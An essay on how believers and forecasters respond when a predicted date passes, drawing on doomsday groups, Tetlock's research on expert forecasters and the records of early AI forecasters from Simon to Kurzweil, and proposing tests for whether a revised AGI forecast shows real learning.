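The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025. Kelly (2025) read them and concluded in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

Thomas Kelly found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. In April 1954 Martin recorded messages telling her to spread the news. In August her follower Charles Laughead, a physician, sent a warning to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. The researchers' notes for 19 December also describe recruitment as almost organised. Those notes are weaker evidence than the earlier documents, because the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then and the researchers could say that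 the recruiting followed a disappointment. But the group had sought followers since April, so it can't have gone from almost no recruiting to a great deal.

Riecken, who was there to observe the group, also helped to produce its reinterpretation. The group revered him as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead told him how much he had sacrificed and why he couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the Christmas message. Nobody can know what she would have written without him, but she had already tried one explanation and would probably have tried another.

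The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly calls Martin's statement recanting, which is too strong, because denying that she had ever meant the prediction literally is itself a reinterpretation. Kelly's better evidence is Martin's later silence. She went on teaching under the name Sister Thedra, but none of the 24 volumes that her later followers compiled defends the flood prophecy or the Christmas message. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian, another leading member, formally recanted.

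Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly had focused too narrowly on recruitment. He thought Kelly should have said more about how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure, and he doubted that the study's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance much. Kelly had argued in the paper that a general belief in UFOs doesn't count, because it was common in those circles and didn't depend on Martin.

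The accounts concern different beliefs, which Bayes' rule can help separate. Someone who merely believed in flying saucers had little reason to expect a flood on 21 December, so a dry day was hardly evidence against that belief. It was strong evidence against the belief that Martin received accurate messages from aliens, because the messages had supplied the date. Martin gave up the prediction but not the method behind it, and she continued to report messages for the rest of her career, so she learned less than Kelly's account suggests. An AGI forecaster who drops a date but keeps trusting the same extrapolation, without any new reason to, has done much the same.

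### The laboratory evidence

Much of the evidence for Festinger's theory comes from experiments, rather than from one flying-saucer group. In these experiments, people write an essay against their own opinion. Some are led to feel that they could refuse, while others are simply told to write it. People who had no choice have an excuse for what they wrote and should feel little dissonance, so the theory predicts that those who felt free will move their opinions further towards the essay.

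Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this experiment with nearly 4,900 people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that 39 laboratories in 19 countries took part. Whether participants felt they had a choice made no significant difference to their attitudes. Those who argued against their own view changed their attitudes more than those who wrote about something neutral, according to a summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal (2024). But dissonance isn't the only possible explanation, since people who have to think up arguments may find some of them convincing.

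The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on this type of experiment as robust evidence for dissonance, a narrower claim than that dissonance doesn't exist. Other psychologists published commentaries, and Sleegers and colleagues (2024) answered them in *When Replication Fails*. A later preprint, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, discusses the failed replication alongside studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing and the new archival work on Martin's group.

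Essay-writing experiments can't show how people respond when a date they believed in passes. But together with Kelly's findings, they weaken the common argument from dissonance theory that a forecaster who has moved a date must be rationalising. A critic needs evidence about the particular forecaster to draw that conclusion.

### The Millerites and the Jehovah's Witnesses

Some religious groups held on to a failed date for generations. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return from a verse in the Book of Daniel about a sanctuary that will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He took the sanctuary to be the earth and the days to be years, and counted from 457 BC to reach a date of about 1843. He later narrowed this to the twelve months ending in March 1844. When that period passed, his follower Samuel Snow calculated a new date of 22 October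 1844, and tens of thousands of people came to expect Christ on that day.

After that day passed too, many Millerites left the movement. Miller admitted that he had been wrong about the date but continued to expect Christ soon. A smaller group still believed the date was right but changed their view of what had happened on it. They decided that the sanctuary was in heaven, and that Christ had begun the final phase of his work there on 22 October. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members, grew out of this group.

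The Adventists kept Miller's arithmetic but replaced the event he had predicted with one in heaven, which nobody on earth could check. They did learn one thing from 1844, since their church doesn't set dates for Christ's return. Miller was franker about the failed prediction, but he too kept his central belief.

The Jehovah's Witnesses had several missed dates to explain. Conway Hall, a London centre for humanist thought, lists 1874, 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975. The Watch Tower Society, which publishes the Witnesses' teachings, reinterpreted 1914 much as the Adventists had reinterpreted 1844. It came to teach that Christ had begun to rule invisibly in heaven in 1914.

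The Watch Tower Society calculated in its publications that 6,000 years of human history would end in autumn 1975, and suggested, without stating it as certain, that Christ's thousand-year reign might begin then. Some Witnesses sold their homes so that they could spend the remaining time preaching. When nothing happened, the Society explained that the count should have started after Eve's creation rather than Adam's, and that nobody knew how much time had passed between the two. In August 1968 its magazine, *The Watchtower*, had warned that this gap might throw the date off, but by weeks or months, not years. By the end of 1977, two years had passed, so a gap of that size could no longer explain the missed date.

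The number of active Witnesses fell slightly in the late 1970s and then grew again, from just over two million to about nine million today. Kelly cites Richard Singelenberg's 1989 study of Dutch Witnesses, which found that the failed 1975 prediction hurt recruitment. Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 review of the Witnesses' history had reached the same conclusion about previous dates. Both results are the opposite of what *When Prophecy Fails* predicts.

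In *How Prophecy Succeeds* (2010), George Chryssides objects to treating the Witnesses' prophecies as forecasts at all. He argues that they use prophecy more to discern a divine plan in history than to predict the future, and that their dates changed mainly because their understanding of biblical chronology changed. One revision of the chronology came in 1935, ten years after the failure of 1925, which supports this view a little. But repeated failed dates were an obvious reason to revise the chronology, and the correction about Eve came soon after 1975. The people who sold their homes had certainly taken the date as a forecast.

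### How often groups survive

Scholars of new religions have long thought that such groups usually survive. J. Gordon Melton wrote in 1985 that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails". As The Journalist's Resource summarises his argument, members may not see a failure in the physical world as a spiritual failure. In a 1999 review, Lorne Dawson warned against relying too heavily on Martin's group but agreed that many groups survive.

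In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the most common outcome in the published case studies is that the group ends. He found that of five groups Melton had presented as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost a large share of its members and one can't be traced. Dawson had counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although his own source described it as defunct.

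The published cases are also a biased sample, because a group that collapses within weeks leaves few records and no members to interview. Suppose 100 groups set a date, and 80 collapse while 20 survive. If historians find 90% of the survivors but only 10% of the collapsed groups, they will study 18 survivors and 8 collapsed groups, and report a survival rate of 69% instead of 20%. The same bias affects AGI forecasts, because people who named a year and then quietly lost interest don't appear in lists of forecasters who moved their dates.

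Survival is also hard to define, because whether a group survived depends on when one checks. Members of a Baha'i sect entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980 to await a nuclear war. Robert Balch and two co-authors reported in 1983 that the failure had left the sect smaller and less enthusiastic, but it lasted long enough for Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues to publish a history of it in 1997 called *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*. The Catholic Apostolic Church expected Christ between 1838 and 1855 and long outlasted that period. According to Conway Hall, it died out because it had made no provision for appointing clergy after Christ's return.

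Kelly also argues that groups do better after a failure if they based the prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they relied on a leader's personal revelation. This fits the Millerites, who could blame the arithmetic and keep the Bible, and Martin's followers, who had only Martin's word. AGI forecasters are closer to the Millerites, because they mostly calculate from public trends in computing power and test results. Anyone can redo the calculation after a miss, although a trend, unlike a verse in Daniel, can stop. Being able to recalculate would probably be enough for the belief in AGI to survive several missed dates, so its survival would be little evidence of whether it's true or whether the people who hold it are learning.

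### How experts defend a failed forecast

People don't need a religious commitment to defend a failed prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As Collins describes the basic method in *Expert Political judgment*, an expert received three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and divided ten points among them by how likely each was. The project is famous for showing that experts forecast badly. *Long range subjective probability*, which later scored some of the project's longest-range questions, complains that reviewers had often exaggerated this finding.

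Tetlock tested whether experts changed their minds as much as the evidence required. Before the outcome was known, he asked them how confident they were in their own view of the situation, and how likely the outcome would be if that view was right and if a rival view was right. He used Bayes' rule to calculate from these answers how much each expert should change their mind, then compared that with how much they did. He also sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when the outcome surprised them, foxes made about 59% of the change Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs about 19%. In some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

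For example, suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory, and an event happens that had a 20% chance if the theory is right and an 80% chance if its rival is right. By Bayes' rule, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to 50%. A typical fox's would fall to about 62%, and a typical hedgehog's only to about 74%. The experts had supplied all the probabilities themselves, so they could not complain that Tetlock had imposed someone else's view of the evidence.

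In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock examined how experts reacted when their forecasts failed and how well their defences protected their confidence. His 2005 book lists seven such defences. The AGI versions below are invented.

| Defence | What an AGI forecaster might say |
|---|---|
| The conditions didn't hold | "I assumed that nobody would slow AI down." |
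| An outside shock intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips." |
| It almost happened | "One company was a single idea away." |
| Off on timing | "AGI is still coming, only a few years later." |
| The world is too unpredictable | "Nobody could have forecast this." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Preparing too early beats preparing too late." |
| Something unlikely happened | "I always gave this a 20% chance." |

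Any of these can be true. The last is a complete answer if the forecaster actually published the 20%, though it gets less believable each time they use it. "The right mistake" is a good argument for precautions if being unprepared would be much worse than preparing for nothing, but a forecaster who uses it is admitting that the forecast was wrong. A forecaster who says that nobody could have known should give a wider range of dates next time.

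Forecasters can reasonably defend a missed prediction by saying "it almost happened" if they also acknowledge when their correct predictions almost failed. Someone who correctly predicted a narrow election result was almost wrong, but few people volunteer this. Experts who use the argument only for their misses will end up more confident than their record justifies.

### Checks on a revised forecast

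The cases above suggest four questions to ask when a forecaster explains a missed prediction or publishes a new date. A reader can answer all four without guessing at the forecaster's motives.

An explanation for a missed prediction is more credible if it was on record before the miss, along with how long a delay it could account for. *The Watchtower* had mentioned the gap between the creation of Adam and Eve in advance, but that warning could excuse a delay of months, and the delay is now more than fifty years. If a forecaster says in 2026 that a shortage of electricity might delay AGI by two years, they can use that explanation in 2029 for a forecast that expired in 2028, but not in 2035. An explanation that appears only after the miss may still be right, as when investigators work out why a bridge fell, but it deserves less trust until it has predicted something else.

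Tetlock's method is the best way to find out whether a forecaster's credence in the underlying theory fell, but few AGI forecasters publish the numbers it needs. The next best evidence is the probability they give to AGI arriving within the next five years. That probability should usually fall after five years without AGI, as in the earlier calculation with "near" and "far" hypotheses.

*Do the revisions go both ways?* If forecasters expect to lower a probability next month, they already have a reason to lower it today. A rational forecaster's expected future probability therefore equals the present one (the martingale property), and nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Predicted dates are a poor test of this, because the survival update moves them later even for a forecaster who reasons perfectly.

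A better test tracks the probability for a fixed year and subtracts the change due only to the passage of time. The invented forecaster in the first section gave AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2030, and a 2027 without AGI should lower this to about 35%. If the forecaster then publishes 25%, the other ten points are a response to bad news for early AGI. If they publish 45%, they have responded to good news. These remaining changes should average zero over many revisions. If rises and falls are equally likely, the chance of five changes in the same direction is 1 in 16. Such a run can come from real news that happened to point one way, but Tetlock's hedgehogs would also produce one if they spread each necessary change over five revisions.

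One test of whether a forecaster has learned from a missed date is whether the new claim could also fail. Moving the date does better on this test than most other responses. A forecaster who moves AGI from 2027 to 2029 can be wrong again in 2029, whereas the Adventists' heavenly event and the Witnesses' invisible reign can't be shown to be wrong. The new forecast should also be at least as precise as the old one. Replacing a named year and test with "in the coming era" makes the forecast harder to refute just when readers have most reason to check it.

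Martin does badly on these questions. Her explanation came after the miss, she kept her trust in the messages, and nobody could test whether the group's light had saved the world. Miller does better because he conceded the date, although he kept the expectation behind it. A single bad answer doesn't show reinterpretation, since a forecaster can fail one question innocently, particularly the one about direction.

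### Three excuses predicted in advance

In 2025 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted how people who expected AGI by 2030 would avoid admitting a miss. They would say that whatever AI exists in 2030 is AGI, or postpone the date by a few years as many times as necessary, or say that AGI was late only because effective altruists or other well-meaning people had delayed it. This prediction is useful because it was written in advance, so readers can compare it with what forecasters do. But someone who had learned from the miss would also change the date, so each response needs a test that separates honest uses from dishonest ones.

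Redefining AGI is legitimate for new forecasts. People who learn that a definition is vague, or that it misses what they care about, should improve it. They should still grade the old forecast by the old definition. If the old forecast didn't define AGI, nobody can grade it, so nobody can say it came true. The same rule applies to sceptics. Someone who says AI will never do a certain task, and decides once AI does it that the task never required intelligence, has redefined intelligence to save a failed prediction.

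Postponing a predicted date for AGI is legitimate when the forecaster can explain why the date moved by that much. If AGI doesn't arrive within the predicted two years, a forecaster who then predicts it within another two years, with the same confidence as before, needs new evidence that it is near. By the third or fourth such postponement, that evidence should be very strong.

A forecaster who claims to have delayed AGI is making the same kind of claim that the Christmas message made about the flood, but it could still be true. A law that stopped companies from training larger models would slow AI down by a mechanism that everyone understands, while nobody could observe the light that Martin's group had spread. To use this excuse, a forecaster should have made the forecast conditional on no slowdown, and should be able to point to a dated event, such as the law taking effect. The event must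 also have delayed AI by about as long as the forecast was off, preferably as estimated by someone other than the forecaster. A campaign for a pause wouldn't qualify if no government or company adopted the pause.

The claim also implies a prediction. If a restriction was holding AI back, progress should speed up when the restriction ends, or should already be faster in countries where it never applied. If neither happens, the forecaster needs another explanation for the miss.

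## Judging the fixed-date claims, from Simon to Kurzweil

People have been attaching dates to human-level AI since the 1950s, and most of the dates that have passed were wrong. The forecasters who were wrong responded in four main ways. Some abandoned the claim, some postponed the date, some redefined the claim so that something easier counted as success, and a few corrected it by admitting the error and changing the belief or method behind it. One person can do several of these at once.

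Websites that collect failed predictions are useful for finding claims but unreliable about their wording. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) gives each claim a single deadline, even where the forecaster gave a range of years or only a probability. The original texts are often more careful, though a few are as bold as their reputation suggests.

### Herbert Simon

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped write one of the first AI programs, made four predictions in a 1957 talk that were supposed to come true within ten years. He published them with his colleague Allen Newell in 1958 and listed them again in a 1994 interview for the magazine Omni, *Herbert A. Simon* (Stewart, 1994). The page *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the 1958 text, which differs from what Simon remembered.

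| Subject | Published wording, 1958 | Simon's version, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem" |
| Music | Critics will accept a computer's music as "possessing considerable aesthetic value" | A computer would compose "music of aesthetic interest" |
| Psychology | Most theories will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Most theories would be computer programs |
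| Chess | A computer will be world champion, unless the rules bar it | A computer would be world champion |

Simon told Stewart that everything except the chess prediction had come true by 1967, though he allowed that people could quibble about "most" psychological theories. He remembered the psychology prediction as slightly harder than it was, because he left out its looser alternative. But he had redefined the theorem and music predictions to be easier, perhaps without noticing. The theorem no longer had to be new, and the music only had to be interesting. Simon had tested the music himself by playing records of computer compositions to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing. They found the music aesthetically interesting, which is a much lower standard than critics agreeing that it had considerable value.

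Simon did admit that he was wrong about chess "by a factor of four", and he postponed the date, saying it would take forty years instead of ten. The new date was very accurate, because forty years from 1957 is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov (though not in a title match). Simon's excuse was that he had expected far more people to work on computer chess. But the only condition in the 1958 text concerned the rules of the game, so he couldn't fairly use that excuse to defend the original forecast.

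Simon never gave up on the predictions. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for a citation, he replied that he considered them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). A colleague quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered him defending the chess prediction on the grounds that such predictions galvanise a field. That may well be true, but a prediction made to inspire people is poor evidence of what the forecaster thinks is likely.

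Simon's most quoted prediction was that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do." People usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, quotes it from 1960. The twenty years therefore ended in 1980, or in 1985 counting from the reprint.

Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground, solving unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the predictions in Simon's essay about who would do which jobs have held up remarkably well.

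But Simon's famous sentence was still wrong, because it was about what machines would be able to do, and comparative advantage only explains who ends up doing the work. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary will still leave him the typing, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. In the same way, people could go on doing some jobs even if machines were capable of all of them. Simon wrote that machines would be capable of any work "technologically" and then discussed separately what would make economic sense. His economic forecast did well and his technological one failed. He didn't forecast mass unemployment or a singularity, so it would be wrong to count their absence against him.

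### I. J. Good

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, originated the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. He also gave dates for it more carefully than anyone else in this period. Muehlhauser found four:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if it comes within a century | 20 years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" (1972 to 1989) |
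| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | "More probable than not" by the end of the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The Archive lists Good's 1965 claim as falsified. But "more probable than not" could mean 55%. In that case, Good gave a 45% chance to what happened, and the miss barely counts against him.

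Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central date from about 1979 to 1994, so the wait grew from 20 years to 24. None of his earlier dates had passed by then, so he can't have been explaining away a miss. He was presumably responding to slow progress in the 1960s. This is closer to correction than anything Simon did, although the new range also turned out to be too early.

Good's later change of mind matters more than the date he predicted. He came to fear the machine, though he still believed it would come. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that Good's 1965 paper opens by saying that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. Good's long-time assistant told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In autobiographical notes from 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival"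 should be "extinction".

### Marvin Minsky and the disputed quotation

Among critics, Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is best known for a prediction he may never have made. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a feature in Life magazine that November, quoted him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months after it began to educate itself, its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers told Darrach that Minsky was being a little optimistic and suggested 15 years instead.

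Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a rebuttal at the time, according to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser cites, and called the quotation "made up" in a 1997 book. There are good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot Shakey throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could work on the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also described watching the robot push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said the team had been changing computers during the visit and had never demonstrated anything to Darrach.

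None of this proves that the quotation was invented, and nobody seems to have found a copy of the rebuttal. But critics don't need the quotation, because in 1967 Minsky wrote under his own name that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", and he said he was convinced of it. Counting a generation as 25 to 30 years, the prediction fell due between 1992 and 1997, and it failed.

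The 1967 sentence also casts doubt on how Minsky later described his views. He recalled that around 1970 he had believed in "realism", which he summed up with a remark by his fellow pioneer John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. The range also conflicts with his 1967 conviction that success would come within a generation. Either Minsky became much less certain between 1967 and 1970, or he remembered his earlier views as more cautious than they had been.

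AI researchers as a group learned more from these failures than Simon did. By the mid-1970s most of them had realised how hard the problem was, and Muehlhauser's sources contain only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. When companies grew excited in the early 1980s about "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, senior researchers warned of disappointment. They introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, before the downturn began.

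### Moravec, Vinge and Yudkowsky

The next dated forecasts extrapolated from trends in computer power. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second. If computer power kept growing at the same pace, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

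The Archive marks him wrong because no computer had humanlike abilities in 2010, while conceding that "the hardware extrapolation held". Hardware beat his schedule. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, and graphics cards for home computers did so in the late 2010s. His date for common humanlike robots is still open, but anyone who took his hardware dates as dates for AI was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, point out that this kind of argument works only if the rest of the job is "grind", meaning it takes hard work and money but no new insight. Their example of an insight nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

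Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Its abstract says that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era will end soon afterwards. The Archive counts this prediction as having failed in 2023.

Later in the essay, Vinge was more specific. He mentioned a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, and to avoid doing the same he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The Archive omits this window, which closes at the end of 2030, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. The abstract's forecast, which came due in 2023, did worse. Someone could argue that people had the means in 2023 and hadn't yet used them, but that would make the claim almost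 impossible to check.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, began by naming early dates for a singularity he hoped for. The Archive files a 1996 essay of his under 2021, though the passage it quotes contains no date. A 2001 text gave 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", as a guess for when his institute's AI would surpass people, and said this depended heavily on funding. The Archive lists the deadline as 2010, which was only the most likely date, but the whole window has now passed. Lack of money might explain a delay at one small institute, but much richer companies also failed to build such an AI by 2020.

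Yudkowsky didn't use that excuse much. He disowned his early writings, telling readers to treat anything from 2001 or before as the work of a different person with the same name. Of the forecasters here, he most clearly abandoned his earlier claims, and this was partly a correction, since he also gave up the belief that a superhuman AI would naturally be good. He still believes in an intelligence explosion, but now says that the outcome is much easier to predict than the date. That position is defensible, but it leaves critics with less to check. One exception is his 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Yudkowsky wins only if AI has wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030.

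### What Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 claim

Ray Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he treats passing it as the arrival of human-level AI. In the test, a judge converses by text with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil separately predicts that the singularity will come in 2045. He described it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability.

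He based both dates on the falling price of computation. For the first, he estimated that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second to do what a human brain does, and expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by around 2020. He expected researchers to spend most of the 2020s working out the brain's methods well enough to copy them in software.

For his 2045 forecast, Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁶ calculations a second per brain by ten billion people, which gives 10²⁶ for all of humanity. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, the machines built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains in 2005.

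Neither date has passed, so neither prediction can have failed yet. The 2029 claim has an unusually good resolution criterion, because in 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 on it. Three judges will each interview the computer and three human rivals for two hours each, and the computer has to fool at least two judges and be ranked as more human than at least two of the people. The length of the interviews matters when comparing this test with a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations.

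Nobody has written such rules for 2045, and "profound transformation" could describe almost anything, including what the internet has already done. The calculation behind the date is easier to check, and hardware has fallen behind it. A graphics card costing about $1,000 now performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second, depending on the precision required, which is still below the level Kurzweil expected by 2020. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, capacity per dollar would have to double about every six months, but it has typically doubled about every two years. Kurzweil expects the pace to increase, and AI might speed up chip design. But if a singularity does arrive in 2045, it will probably be for reasons other than those in his calculation.

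Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, criticised Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which treats the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing as one accelerating process. They tested the law by imagining small changes to history. A meteor or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have stopped Europe from industrialising when it did. If so, no law fixed when these things happened. They thought the trend in computing was much more robust, since it had continued through several changes of technology and it's hard to imagine a modern economy without it. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 depend only on the computing trend, so they could still be right even if the broader law is wrong.

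Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) rather than postponing them, which is rare. His first date was extremely early by the standards of 1999 but is now unremarkable, and it may turn out to be right. But a forecaster who learns a great deal about a subject in 25 years would usually change an estimate at least slightly, so the unchanged date is only weak evidence that he was taking new developments into account.

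### Who should grade Kurzweil?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, and both years have passed. He graded the 2009 list himself. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised outside assessments of both lists. Armstrong and colleagues treat investigations commissioned by Kurzweil as self-grading, since nothing showed that the assessors were independent.

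| Predictions for | Graded by | Statements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, one count | 108 | 102 correct (94%) |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, another count | 147 | 127 correct (86%) |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers, 531 verdicts | 172 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false, 11% undecidable |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers, in 2020 | 105 | More than half of the verdicts plainly "false" |

The nine volunteers assessed the statements in random order, and some assessed more than others. One assessed all 172, supplying about a third of the verdicts. Giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point, so that person didn't distort them. A separate group recruited through the website Youtopia was harsher, rating 57% of the statements false or weakly false, but Armstrong and colleagues gave their work less weight because it was neither blinded nor randomised.

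The gap must come mainly from how Kurzweil read his predictions, because both he and the volunteers were lenient about dates. The volunteers counted a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011. Kurzweil's total of 127 included 12 that he called "essentially correct", meaning that they came true a year or two late, but he would still have scored 78% without them. He also broke the text into fewer statements than Armstrong did, but this matters less. He defended even his errors, saying that the predictions considered wrong "were not all wrong".

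Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for ten-year predictions, many of them specific. It's hard to say how impressive, because nobody recorded in 1999 how likely each prediction seemed. Someone who predicts that computers will be faster and smaller in ten years will be right without knowing much. Armstrong and colleagues were less impressed by how Kurzweil graded his own predictions, which suggested to them that he makes poor use of feedback. They advised readers to pay more attention to his model than to his judgment.

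Kurzweil's results for 2019 make that advice more doubtful. He did worse over twenty years than over ten, though if steady trends were the strength of his method, the longer period should have given them more time to show through the noise. The volunteer assessors, recruited through a rationalist website, may have been unusually strict, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the same kind of people graded his predictions for 2009.

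Inaccurate summaries can also make his record of predictions look worse than it is. The Archive attributes to him the prediction that computers would "routinely pass the Turing Test" in 2019, but in his 1999 book he predicted that by then there would be reports of computers passing, which knowledgeable observers wouldn't accept. Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling 2029 one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", and his claim of consistency deserves to be believed on the Turing test.

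Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 mainly by redefining them, counting as correct many statements that outsiders reading the same words called false. That is a reason to settle now who will judge his prediction for 2029. His bet with Kapor does so for one version of the claim. If Kurzweil loses the bet and points to some other test that a computer has passed, readers will be able to see that he has changed the test.

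### Ninety-five predictions

The cases above are famous partly because they are embarrassing. Armstrong and Sotala tried to be more systematic. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 were about when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if they gave one with a 50% probability. When a forecaster dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged, on the grounds that the two kinds were about equally common. He labelled 62 "expert" and 33 "non-expert", the latter mostly from writers, journalists and amateurs.

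Predictions that AI was 16 to 25 years away were the most common. They made up 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). A popular explanation for such a cluster is that twenty years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence for this explanation. They also found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and the predicted waits were distributed much like those in the other predictions. The experts often disagreed by fifty years.

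In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. Earlier research on expertise had led them to expect this. People become good at judgments when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar problems, and someone predicting the first human-level AI gets no such feedback.

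Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict wonderful technologies for just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by them. It is named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about nine would have been that small by chance.

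AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested whether older people predict shorter waits for AI, as they should if the law is true, since they have less time left. The correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero, at −0.017. Maes's original observation was about people who hoped to upload their minds into computers, and according to Kevin Kelly, who named the law, nobody kept the data. AI Impacts suggests that the law might still hold for uploading, which could save someone's life more directly than human-level AI would. There is little support for the critics' claim that AI forecasters pick dates early enough to save themselves.

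Muehlhauser showed how the sample is biased. Of 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The searchers worked for an institute with ties to the futurists, and most of the interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Searchers who knew more machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

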